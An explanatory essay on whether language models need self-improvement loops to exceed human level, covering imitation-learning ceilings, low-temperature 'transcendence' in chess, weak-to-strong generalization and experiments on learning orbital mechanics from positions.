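# Whether AI needs self-improvement loops to surpass human level

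## The argument that human data sets a ceiling

Large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are neural networks that produce text one small piece at a time. They get most of their knowledge from text that people wrote, and they already outdo people at many tasks. Some researchers think that training on imitation levels off near human level, and that going further requires a self-improvement loop, a process that scores or selects a system's own outputs and uses them to improve the system or its successor. Others think imitation has no such limit. The answer affects how fast AI will progress, because a loop can run only as fast as something can score its outputs, which might take a millisecond for a proof checker or several years for a drug trial.

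### How pretraining works

Developers first split text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model reads a sequence of tokens and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the token the writer used would have received a higher probability. Pretraining consists of trillions of these steps and produces a base model.

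The quantity that training reduces is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of T tokens it is

L = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the actual token xₜ after reading everything before it. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum (in natural logarithms), and a token at 0.01 adds 4.6. Confident mistakes therefore cost a great deal.

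Even an ideal model would not reach zero, because human writing is not fully predictable. Let q stand for the true frequencies with which people continue any given passage. The expected loss then splits into two parts:

H(q, p) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

H(q) is the entropy of human writing, the unpredictability that remains however good the model is. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the human frequencies, and it is zero only when the two are equal. So a model that fits human text perfectly continues every passage in each possible way exactly as often as people do.

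Suppose that 85% of the people who write "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and 10% with "Sydney". The model with the lowest loss gives "Sydney" a probability of 10%. It may well have the correct fact in its weights, but training rewards it for making the error as often as people do. The probability of "Sydney" also depends on context, falling almost to zero if the passage comes from an atlas and rising if it comes from a schoolchild's quiz answers.

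### The argument in steps

The usual case for a ceiling starts from this picture. As Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, explains it, pretraining depends on what people have learned and written down. Post-training, the later phase that turns a base model into a useful assistant, has often relied on people who rate the model's answers, so it depends on human opinion too. In premises:

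1. Imitation training pushes a model towards the distribution of human text.
2. That distribution contains human-level performance and nothing better.
3. A model that fits a distribution performs no better than the performances in it.
4. Therefore a model that is to exceed human level needs a training signal from some other source.

Premise 3 usually goes unstated, but the argument is invalid without it. The premise is also less obvious than it looks, because someone who copies the majority answer to each question from ten imperfect exam scripts can outscore all ten candidates.

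The best-known defence of the conclusion is *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an April 2025 essay by David Silver and Richard Sutton. Both are leading figures in reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error from a reward. Silver led much of the work on DeepMind's game-playing programs, and Sutton helped to found the field. They write that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but that in isolation it "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important tasks. They give three kinds of reasons, which need separate treatment because each could be true while the others are false.

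Human text is running out. Silver and Sutton argue that most of the high-quality sources that could still improve a strong system have already been used in training or soon will be. According to figures collected in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), the computing power of the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. By a common rule of thumb, the amount of training text should grow with the square root of compute, so it would have to double every year. People do not write twice as much every year. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected training runs to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032.

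Laboratories have meanwhile moved computing power into the later phases of training. When xAI launched its model Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pretraining. Genewein and colleagues, who work mostly at Google DeepMind, think that systems may get past a shortage of good data "relatively smoothly" by training on data from their own interactions, in simulation and in the world. (Text that models write for one another carries a risk of its own, model collapse, in which errors build up from one generation to the next.)

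But a shortage of text is no reason to expect a plateau at *human* level in particular. If text runs out, pretraining would stall at whatever level models have reached by then, which could be well below or well above that of a skilled person. Silver and Sutton also say that progress from human data is demonstrably slowing, but they cite no measurement of the slowdown.

**Content.** Text contains only what people know, and an endless supply of it would not change that. A theorem that nobody has proved is in no textbook, and Silver and Sutton say the same of new technologies and scientific breakthroughs. Unlike the supply claim, this one places the limit at human knowledge. The limit is tighter if "what people know" means only what somebody has stated than if it also includes everything that follows from the whole record taken together, even conclusions that no reader has drawn.

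The training objective rewards a model for matching people, so doing well counts only where people did well too, as the Canberra example shows. If a model worked out something its sources had missed, the objective would penalise it for writing the discovery where a human author would have written the standard view. This claim does not depend on what the model knows, so more text would not solve the problem. A different training signal might, and so might a different way of getting answers from the same model.

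Silver has illustrated the problem with two analogies, one about the supply of human data and one about its content. He has compared human data to a fossil fuel, which gave the field a fast start but runs down with use. He has also imagined a model trained in a world where everyone believes the Earth is flat. The model would retain that error until it could test the claim itself, and no amount of flat-Earth text would correct it.

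### Human level, compared with whom?

"Human level" can mean several things, and the height of the ceiling depends on which is meant. Genewein and colleagues set artificial general intelligence at roughly the median person on most cognitive tasks. They set superintelligence at a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the experts to the technology of 2010, because otherwise the experts could match any system by first building a superintelligence and then asking it. Two other standards fall between these: the skilled expert in a field, which is the most useful default, and the best individual alive.

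Grant all the premises, and suppose a model that fits human text perfectly. It would fare differently against each yardstick:

| Yardstick | What the perfect imitator could reach |
|---|---|
| Median person | Well above, in most fields, since the text includes the work of experts in all of them |
| Skilled expert | Level with the expert when the context calls for expert writing; above any one expert in breadth |
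| Best person | Level at most, and with few examples to learn from |
| Large organisation | Below it in any single answer; many copies working together might match or pass it |

The last row matters most for forecasts. Software can run faster than a brain, and anyone with the hardware can copy it without loss, including its memories. For reasons like these, Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence once collectives of AI systems are counted. They add that a system at expert level across a broad range of tasks, but above it in none, would arguably already be a kind of superintelligence. So the ceiling argument, even if it is sound, limits only the quality of one answer. Even a perfect fit to human text would not settle whether a million expert-level systems that run continuously and share what they learn could together produce something that no human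 organisation could.

### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton want to replace human text with experience, meaning data that a system generates by acting in an environment and observing the result. Such data can grow harder and richer as the system improves, whereas the system soon outgrows any fixed procedure for making synthetic data. They expect systems in this "era of experience" to learn continuously over months or years, act through computers and instruments as well as conversation, and reason in ways that need not resemble human thought.

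Silver and Sutton's proposal depends mostly on rewards. In much of post-training, a person judges an answer before anyone has acted on it. They argue that this sets an "impenetrable ceiling", because a system cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. Kahn illustrates the point with the 2016 match between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. In the second game, expert commentators took AlphaGo's 37th move for a mistake, but it later proved a key to winning the game. Raters giving a thumbs up or thumbs down would probably have trained AlphaGo not to play it.

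The remedy is a grounded reward, which measures consequences such as exam results for a language tutor, the tensile strength of a new material, or carbon dioxide levels for a climate project. People can still supply it. Someone who eats a cake and reports on the taste is giving grounded feedback, while an expert who marks the recipe on paper is prejudging it. The objection therefore doesn't cover all human involvement. It also doesn't apply to post-training that uses an automatic check, such as whether a program runs or a sum is correct, and the essay welcomes work of that kind by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek.

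The main evidence in the essay is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems in a formal language a computer can check. It began with around a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more using feedback from the checker. In 2024 it reached silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The loop carried AlphaProof past what imitation had achieved at the time, but silver-medal standard is below the best people, and formal proof is about as favourable a field as any because checking is easy and nearly infallible. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier reinforcement learning mastered closed problems with one clear reward, including board games in which AlphaZero became superhuman through self-play, but never extended to open-ended ones. Language models replaced it as the dominant approach because human text gave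 them breadth.

For open-ended fields, the essay argues from history. A system trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, one from 1,000 years ago by God, and one from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each of these explanations through experiments, and the essay argues that a system that cannot experiment will remain "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". The example is persuasive about questions that nobody had tested, but it tells us less about a corpus from the 2020s, which records a vast number of experiments and the theories people drew from them, and may contain evidence against some of those theories.

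Learning from experience can require physical experiments, which take time and money even when nothing breaks. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) reports on a panel in Heidelberg in September 2025, where the particle physicist Kyle Cranmer said that reinforcement learning can be expected to work where experiments are fast and practically free. His colleague Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad gave the example of the magnets that steer protons around the Large Hadron Collider, where a single wrong trial would melt the beam pipe. Silver agreed that the method suits areas where a system can learn from small mistakes. Silver and Sutton had already noted that drug trials cannot finish overnight, and that this may act as a "natural brake" on AI self-improvement.

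### From the essay to a company

Silver's position has hardened since. In Heidelberg he said that giving a system human knowledge leaves open the deepest question for AI, which is "how it can learn for itself to solve ...". This is a claim about what is worth building, and someone could accept it while doubting that any ceiling exists. Two months later, the abstract of Silver's (2025) Cambridge talk, *The Era of Experience*, described the move away from human data as inevitable.

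By then he was leaving Google DeepMind. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, the largest seed round in Europe to date, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*. The six ‘cofounders’ had joined by September, four of them from DeepMind. One, Junhyuk Oh, was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms, and Kahn takes his arrival as a sign that the company will try to automate part of its own research.

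Ineffable's plan goes further than the essay. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written by Huang and Lin for Sequoia, a venture capital firm that has invested in the company, describes the plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." The essay's claim was only that imitation *in isolation* falls short, and AlphaProof started from human proofs. Someone can believe that human data sets a ceiling and still think human text is the best place to start. If Ineffable succeeded, that would show that a system can do without human data, but not that human data holds a system back. Failure would not show that imitation is enough either, because learning everything from scratch might be too expensive.

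Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have likewise founded Oak Lab to build systems that never stop learning. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* records their view that synthetic data is "a big mistake" because the world is so much more complex than any simulator that a system has to keep correcting its approximations against the real thing. They therefore disagree with those who hope simulated data will smoothly replace scarce text.

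Other prominent researchers have left large laboratories with related doubts, including Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models. But The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* notes that some researchers at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, still expect much more progress from language models. The two camps are closer than their slogans suggest, since the laboratories' current language models already combine pretraining with reinforcement learning. They disagree about how much each method contributes, and whether what the models learn from human data will eventually limit the rest.

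If AI can surpass human level, it might do so in several ways. Imitating human data might be enough, either because a model can combine many people's knowledge and cancel out their separate errors, or because predicting human text well takes more ability than writing it. If imitation isn't enough, a system could improve through self-play, through reinforcement learning on tasks with an automatic check, or through data and tasks that models make for themselves. All of these methods face difficulty in fields where answers can't be checked automatically. The remaining route is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors.

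## How a pure imitator can outperform the people it imitates

The ceiling argument assumes that a model that fits a distribution performs no better than the performances in it. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) formalized this assumption and found that it holds for a model that answers exactly as it learned to, but can fail for the same model after one setting is changed. They use the term "transcendence" for cases where a model that only imitates a set of experts outperforms the best of them.

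### Why exact imitation stays below the best expert

Suppose k experts produce the training data. They might be chess players, and fᵢ(y|x) is the probability that player i chooses move y in position x. If every player meets every position equally often, the data follow the average of their habits:

M(y|x) = (1/k) · Σᵢ fᵢ(y|x)

A reward r(x, y) scores each move. The quality of any player f is the average reward over the positions in some test:

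R(f) = averageₓ [ Σᵧ f(y|x) · r(x, y) ]

A model f̂ transcends its experts if

R(f̂) > maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

The standard is strict because a model must beat the best expert, not just the average one. The reward also plays no part in training.

Zhang and colleagues assume unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit anything. Such a model matches M exactly. It then plays as if it drew one of the experts at random before each move and did what that expert would do, so its reward is the average of theirs:

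R(M) = (1/k) · Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

This is Proposition 1 of the paper. The proof uses the fact that reward is linear in the probabilities. An equal mixture of the players therefore earns the average of their rewards, which can't exceed the best player's reward, even with more data or a bigger network.

But the proof assumes that the model samples its answers in the proportions it learned, and that every expert covers every input equally often. Either assumption can fail in practice, and then an imitator can beat its experts.

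### Lower temperature turns sampling into a vote

Temperature, written τ, is a setting that developers choose when they sample from a model. In the usual form, it raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities alone, while a temperature near 0 makes the model choose its most probable answer every time. (The proofs in *Transcendence* use a slightly different formula with the same limit.)

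Suppose an expert finds the best move with probability 0.5 and plays each of five bad moves with probability 0.1. If the best move scores 1 and the others 0, the expert averages 0.5, and so does a perfect imitator sampled at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the imitator averages 0.25 / (0.25 + 5 × 0.01), or about 0.83, and its average approaches 1 as the temperature approaches zero. The model's weights don't change. It already gave the best move the highest probability, and lowering the temperature makes it copy the expert's mistakes less often.

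This example needs only one expert, whose errors are scattered. A model of several experts can outperform them even if each one tends to repeat the same error. Suppose two players each find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise make a favourite mistake, a different one for each. At low temperature, a model of either player alone would almost always make that player's mistake, since it has a probability of 60%. A model of both gives the best move 40% and each mistake 30%, so lowering the temperature makes it choose the best move. This is why Zhang and colleagues describe low temperature as an implicit majority vote among the experts.

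The vote does harm when the experts share a mistake. Suppose they find the best move 40% of the time, fall for the same tempting error 50% of the time, and play some other bad move in the remaining 10%:

| Temperature | Score when errors scatter | Score when experts share a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Near 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

When people share a mistake, a low-temperature model does worse than the people it learned from, because they sometimes got the move right. Similarly, a low temperature would correct the model that sometimes names Sydney as the capital of Australia, but it would only make a model trained in a world where people believe the Earth is flat more consistent in its error. By Proposition 2, sufficiently low temperatures produce transcendence if and only if always choosing the most probable answer beats the best expert. Whether it does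 depends on how people's errors are distributed, which can differ between fields.

Voting is also harder in language than in chess. A chess move has one name, but a correct answer can be worded in many ways. Because temperature acts on tokens rather than meanings, a correct answer whose probability is split among twenty phrasings can lose to a wrong answer with one common phrasing. Developers can get around this by sampling many complete answers and counting how often each conclusion appears. Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures improved several language models' scores on SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test. They didn't compare the models with the people who wrote the training text, so the result supports the noise-removal mechanism but doesn't show transcendence.

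### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested this directly by training transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next move in human chess games. The games came from a database of about a billion played in 2023 on Lichess, an online chess server that rates its players. They trained three models with 50 million parameters each, using only games by players rated up to 1000 for the first, 1300 for the second and 1500 for the third. The training data gave each game as a string of characters with its final result, and included no board, rules or scores for moves.

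Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a chess program. The levels had Lichess ratings of roughly 1550, 1840 and 2140. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The first was therefore about 450 to 500 points better than anyone in its training data. The two models outperformed the players they imitated only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them.

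To find where the gain came from, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games by the 1000-cap model and compared each low-temperature move with 100 moves the model might have made at temperature 1. They used Stockfish to estimate how likely each move was to lead to a win. Low temperature raised the chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but much of this came from a few positions with far larger gains. The model matched Stockfish's first choice only 30% of the time, up from 23%. It improved largely by avoiding blunders at moments that decided the game.

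Zhang and colleagues attribute the 1500-cap model's failure to a lack of diversity. They suggest that a player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in this way. At higher levels, more of the mistakes would be shared by everyone. In positions that occurred often in the data, they found that people's moves varied less as the rating cap rose. This measure leaves out most of the middlegame, because almost every position there is unique.

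Another possible explanation is that the network couldn't play any better. No model got much past 1500, and all three used the same small network, which had to keep track of the board from text alone. A separate test on artificial data supports diversity as a cause, since a simple classifier outperformed all five noisy experts it learned from when their errors varied widely and the temperature was low. But the chess results alone don't show whether the limit came from the games or the network.

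### Denoising, selection and generalisation

Cancelling errors is one way for an imitator to outperform the best member of the group it imitates. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add two others in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* and test all three in an invented world of about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts, such as where a fictional character died. Because the names were new, no language model could have learned the facts in pretraining. Simulated experts, each with limited knowledge, wrote paragraphs about this world, and the researchers trained models on those paragraphs.

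*Skill denoising* is the vote described above. In one test, each expert knew 20% of the facts and held a random wrong belief about each of the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero, but at temperature 1 it was only about as accurate as the experts. For a typical fact, about 20 experts agree on the correct answer and the other 80 are spread across many wrong ones, so the correct answer can be the most common even though most experts are wrong.

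*Skill selection* works because people write more about what they know. It breaks the assumption of equal coverage, and in principle it needs no change of temperature. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's. On a test split evenly between the fields, each scores 60%. If each writes nine-tenths of the text in their own field, a faithful imitator scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 84%. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that such an imitator can transcend only if

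averageₓ [ (r(a, x) − r(b, x)) · (g(a|x) − g(b|x)) ] > 0

where r(a, x) is a's expected reward on question x and g(a|x) is a's share of the text about it. In words, whoever writes more on a question must tend to be the one who answers it better.

In the invented world, selection let models reach almost perfect accuracy from experts who each knew 10% of the facts, or even 1%, provided there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects. Wrong beliefs in this test again substituted one entity for another, so some of the gain may have come from errors that cancelled out. Outside the laboratory, people may not keep to subjects they know well. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, points out that the people who write most about conspiracy theories or pseudoscience are often the least accurate, and an imitator would reproduce their errors.

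*Skill generalisation* covers questions that no expert can answer. One expert might know who wrote a film and another which award that writer won, while neither can say which award the film's writer won. Abreu and colleagues argue that a model can learn to join such facts because joining is simpler than memorising. A model that memorises has to store every two-step answer in its training data, say D of them. A model that joins facts stores the F single facts and one rule for chaining them, which has some fixed cost c. If training favours simpler solutions, the model will learn the rule once

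D > F + c

The examples have to come from experts who know both steps, so D is limited by how much each expert knows.

This was the hardest test. The billion-parameter model learned nearly all the single facts and saw 80,000 two-step examples from within individual experts' fields. On two-step questions that crossed fields, it scored 34%, compared with 20% for guessing from simple associations. Varying the wording of the single-fact paragraphs more raised the score to 37%. When the model could write down the intermediate answer first, it scored over 60%. Writing down that step makes the task easier by reducing it to another case of selection, since it splits a question nobody could answer into two that somebody could.

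### Students that outperform their teachers

In 2023 a team at OpenAI reported what looked like another case of an imitator beating its source. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As a stand-in, they had a small language model label examples and trained a much larger one on those labels, errors included. They measured the result by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

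PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the large model's score when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 0.5.

The student models consistently outperformed the weaker models that taught them. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between its supervisor's performance and the performance GPT-4 reaches when trained on correct labels. It recovered nearly 80% when its training also rewarded confident predictions. The results were much poorer for reward modelling, in which a model predicts which of several chatbot answers people will prefer.

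This evidence is less relevant to whether AI can surpass humans than it might seem. Burns and colleagues attribute the gain to elicitation, meaning that the large model had already learned how to do the tasks and the weak labels only indicated which task to do. It had learned from text by people far more capable than the small teacher. The researchers call this "pretraining leakage" and warn that it may make the problem artificially easy. A model learning to surpass humans would have no text by superhuman writers to learn from.

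Later work supports the elicitation reading for language models. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, examined hundreds of versions of two open model families, saved at different points in pretraining. Early versions failed to outperform their teachers, and the ability appeared fairly abruptly later in pretraining. In a simplified mathematical model, they also proved that the student improves at first and then stalls at a level set by the teacher's systematic bias, which, as with voting, does not cancel out the way scattered errors do.

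Theorists have also found that a student can outperform its teacher because it cannot copy the teacher perfectly. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes earlier results in which the strong student is unable to fit the weak teacher's mistakes, and the gain grows with the mismatch between the two models. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds that too much training on the teacher's labels causes the student to overfit to them. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), teacher and student solve the same kind of linear problem, and the student sees too few labels to reproduce the teacher exactly. Lowering the temperature also makes a model depart from exact imitation, but after training rather than during it.

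The gain has limits even in theory. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) studied a simple type of network in which the student's error can shrink as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error tenfold can cut the student's a hundredfold. This matches a known upper bound on the improvement, and under other conditions the student doesn't improve on its teacher at all.

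Practical methods have improved too, though unevenly. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of them spent a week tuning earlier methods on a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Methods devised by AI agents recovered up to 97%, with a student of four billion parameters. When the team tried one of the agents' better methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, its score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. A student that recovered the entire gap would only match the same model trained on correct answers.

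### How far the gains reach

How large the gains from imitation look depends on what counts as beating people. Cunningham distinguishes four grades of superhuman performance. In the first, a model has a smaller error than the average person. In the second, it has a smaller error than the average of everyone's answers. In the third, which corresponds to transcendence, it has a smaller error than the best single person over a whole set of questions. In the most demanding grade, which he calls "super-strong", it has a smaller error than the best person on each separate question. He thinks imitation can easily reach every grade except the super-strong one by removing noise and combining specialists.

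Denoising can only give a model answers that some of its sources already give, and selection can at most match the best source on each question. Both are still valuable because no person is the best source on everything or at their best all the time. Consistency matters most in long tasks. Someone who gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task without error in 37% of attempts. At 99.9% per step, they will do so in 90%. A model could therefore complete long tasks that every expert fails, even if an expert could have done each step.

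These gains from denoising need no self-improvement loop, but they happen only once. At temperature zero, a model gives one fixed answer to each question. A successor trained to imitate those answers perfectly would give the same ones, leaving no variation for another vote to remove.

Generalisation can go further, letting an imitator answer questions that none of the people it imitates could. Cunningham wrote in 2023 that he had no clear example of a question that a language model could answer accurately and no human could. Such examples are hard to recognise where human opinion defines the right answer. The two-step questions are a small-scale example, since none of the simulated experts could answer them. The group still held all the necessary knowledge, and the right two experts could have answered each question together.

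But the facts that follow from a group's knowledge can outnumber the facts the group knows. The invented world's 54,500 facts implied almost 65,000 two-step facts that no single expert knew, and longer chains would add more. If the human record is similar, an imitator that could reliably combine its parts would know a great deal that no person has worked out. Research is harder than the experiment, however, because each question in the experiment specified which facts to combine. A scientist has to find the few useful combinations among an enormous number of possible ones, and any error in the record carries over into the conclusions.

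Zhang and colleagues write that denoising gives no evidence that a model can produce novel solutions beyond what a human expert could. Abreu and colleagues leave "skill discovery" outside their framework. An imitator could acquire a skill that none of its sources had only if predicting them required that skill.

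## Why predicting human text may demand more than human ability

Predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a writer picks two prime numbers, 53 and 71, multiplies them and writes "3763, 53, 71". The writer only has to multiply, but a model predicting the line from left to right gets 3763 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. Factoring a number this small is merely tedious, but no known method would let an ordinary computer factor the product of two primes hundreds of digits long in a reasonable time.

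Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, uses lists like this one in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* to argue that imitation training keeps rewarding ability beyond human level. He accepts that no GPT (OpenAI's family of language models) will factor very large numbers, but argues that a predictor may need more intelligence than the author it predicts. A scientific paper reports a result that its authors may not have been able to guess before they ran the experiment, and a news story reports events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. Authors also spend hours or days on passages that a model has to predict with a fixed number of computing steps per token.

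If he is right, the ceiling argument fails at its second premise, that human text contains human-level performance and nothing better. For example, a paper's results section gives the outcome of an experiment more accurately than any expert could have predicted it, because the researchers ran the experiment. Human text contains many such answers, which people got by observing the world and could not have worked out by reasoning alone.

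### Tycho Brahe's journal

The page *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* (If Anyone Builds It), from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, illustrates this with a thought experiment. In the late 1500s the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets night after night. Johannes Kepler later used the records to discover that planets move in ellipses, which helped Isaac Newton develop his theory of gravitation. In the thought experiment, an AI trained only on texts written up to 1601 has to predict each entry in Brahe's journal. Training would strengthen any part of the network that helped predict when Mars would next appear to reverse direction across the sky, even though Brahe, who only had to record what he saw, couldn't have worked this out himself.

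Suppose the journal places Mars in one of 100 regions of the sky. A model with no information about the planet's position gives each region a probability of 1% and has a loss of 4.6 per entry. A model that has learned the orbit well enough to narrow the choice to two equally likely regions has a loss of 0.69. Learning the orbit this well therefore lowers a model's loss by 3.9 per entry, whether or not anyone alive in 1601 had learned it.

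A person's loss in predicting text, like a model's, is the sum of the unavoidable entropy H(q) and the divergence of their predictions from the true frequencies q. If the best human predictor assigns probabilities h, that divergence is KL(q ‖ h), which is above zero unless h matches q exactly. A model that matches the best human's loss can therefore still reduce its own by KL(q ‖ h).

In the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay, several critics accepted this much but objected to the stronger claim that it is "naked mathematical truth" that a GPT's training task is harder than being a human. People's own tasks have no natural upper limit either. A brain predicts what the eyes are about to see, and no brain does so perfectly. Comparing the two tasks therefore requires specifying how well each must be done. Predicting the internet almost perfectly is surely harder than getting by as a person,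 but predicting it as well as some actual model does might not be. The critics also pointed out that we can infer little from the minimum of a loss function about how close a particular network will get to it.

### People and models at the same game

Language models passed people at next-token prediction early. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people read passages from the web one token at a time and guess what came next. Over 18,530 guesses, the participants averaged 29% correct. GPT-3, a model from 2020, scored 56%, and a model with only 125 million parameters outscored every participant. Practice hardly helped. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, still scored between 26% and 32%.

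Part of the gap arose because models divide text in a way that is unfamiliar to people. The gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens, though this filter also removed many of the rare names that are in models' training data but that people don't know.

Guessing one token also leaves out confidence, which the training loss measures. Nobody can give probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens, so a second game showed 54 people two candidates at a time, the real next token and one that the smallest version of GPT-2 had proposed, and asked for odds between them. Such odds are enough to recover a person's probability for the true token y after a context c:

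h(y|c) = 1 / Σₓ [ h(x|c) / h(y|c) ]

The researchers estimated the sum from a sample of likely tokens. People again did worse on this measure than the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters. This result is less certain than the first because it is based on 120 passages, people are bad at giving calibrated odds, and some participants found the scoring hard to understand.

So human level did not limit models on next-token prediction, the task used in pretraining. But GPT-2 wrote poorly and was not considered superhuman at anything else. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, even when they differ only in details that don't affect the text's quality. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may predict better than people because they store more general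 knowledge, and that a good predictor may still be bad at planning. A model can reach a lower loss than any human through many small advantages of this kind, without any insight into how the world works.

### Why training may miss what it rewards

An objective can reward an ability that training never produces. Some abilities need more computation than the network performs, as with the large primes. Others reduce the average loss too little. If journals like Brahe's supplied one token in every million, learning the orbit of Mars would lower the loss by about 0.000004, and a network of limited size would gain more by learning something that comes up more often. There may also be an easier way to make the same predictions. For example, if training repeatedly went over one finite journal, the network could memorise it.

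In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) in effect ran the Brahe experiment under ideal conditions. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and encoded the positions of the bodies at regular intervals as sequences of tokens. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on these 20 billion tokens to predict the next position. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position, even for solar systems it had not seen.

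The researchers then tested whether the model had got from Kepler to Newton. By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The team fine-tuned the model, meaning that they trained it further on a small amount of new data, to output the force at each point of an orbit. They reasoned that a model which already relied on Newtonian mechanics would need only a few examples. For our own solar system they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the model's predictions for the rest were poor.

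Next they fine-tuned it on thousands of solar systems. To find which law its answers followed, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different laws, all nonsense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. As a control, the researchers gave a very simple learning method the true masses, positions and velocities, and it recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

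A similar test on the board game Othello suggests what the models had learned instead. Vafa and colleagues took a network trained to predict moves and fine-tuned it to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board often contained errors, but its legal moves frequently matched those on the real board. The network had kept track of enough of the position to predict the next move, which was all that its training task required.

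The same may be true of the planets. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so Kepler's ellipses described every orbit, and a model that had learned to fit ellipses would have gained almost nothing from the concept of force. The result is therefore mixed evidence for the Brahe argument. The model learned from positions alone to predict planets far better than Brahe could, but it did not show a grasp of the deeper theory that would have carried over to new problems. If Anyone Builds It cites findings of this kind in a note, and claims only that training on human data is enough "in principle".

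### Kepler or Newton

Two studies from 2026 looked into why Newton's law had not appeared. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the coordinates were turned into tokens. The original study had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were close in space. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could hardly have computed a force that depends on distance.

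Liu and colleagues then gave new transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. To see what the networks had learned, they used linear probes, which test whether a weighted sum of a network's internal activity gives a particular quantity. When the network could use the last 100 positions, it encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost exactly (R² of 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit) and force less well (about 0.9). When it could use only the last two, R² rose to 0.999 for force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse.

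The network with the longer view also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force computed from two. This is a problem for the Brahe argument, because the shallower theory gave lower prediction error, which is the only thing training reduces. Newton's theory appeared only after the researchers shortened the network's view, and they chose that restriction because they already knew that in Newtonian mechanics two successive positions are enough to determine the next.

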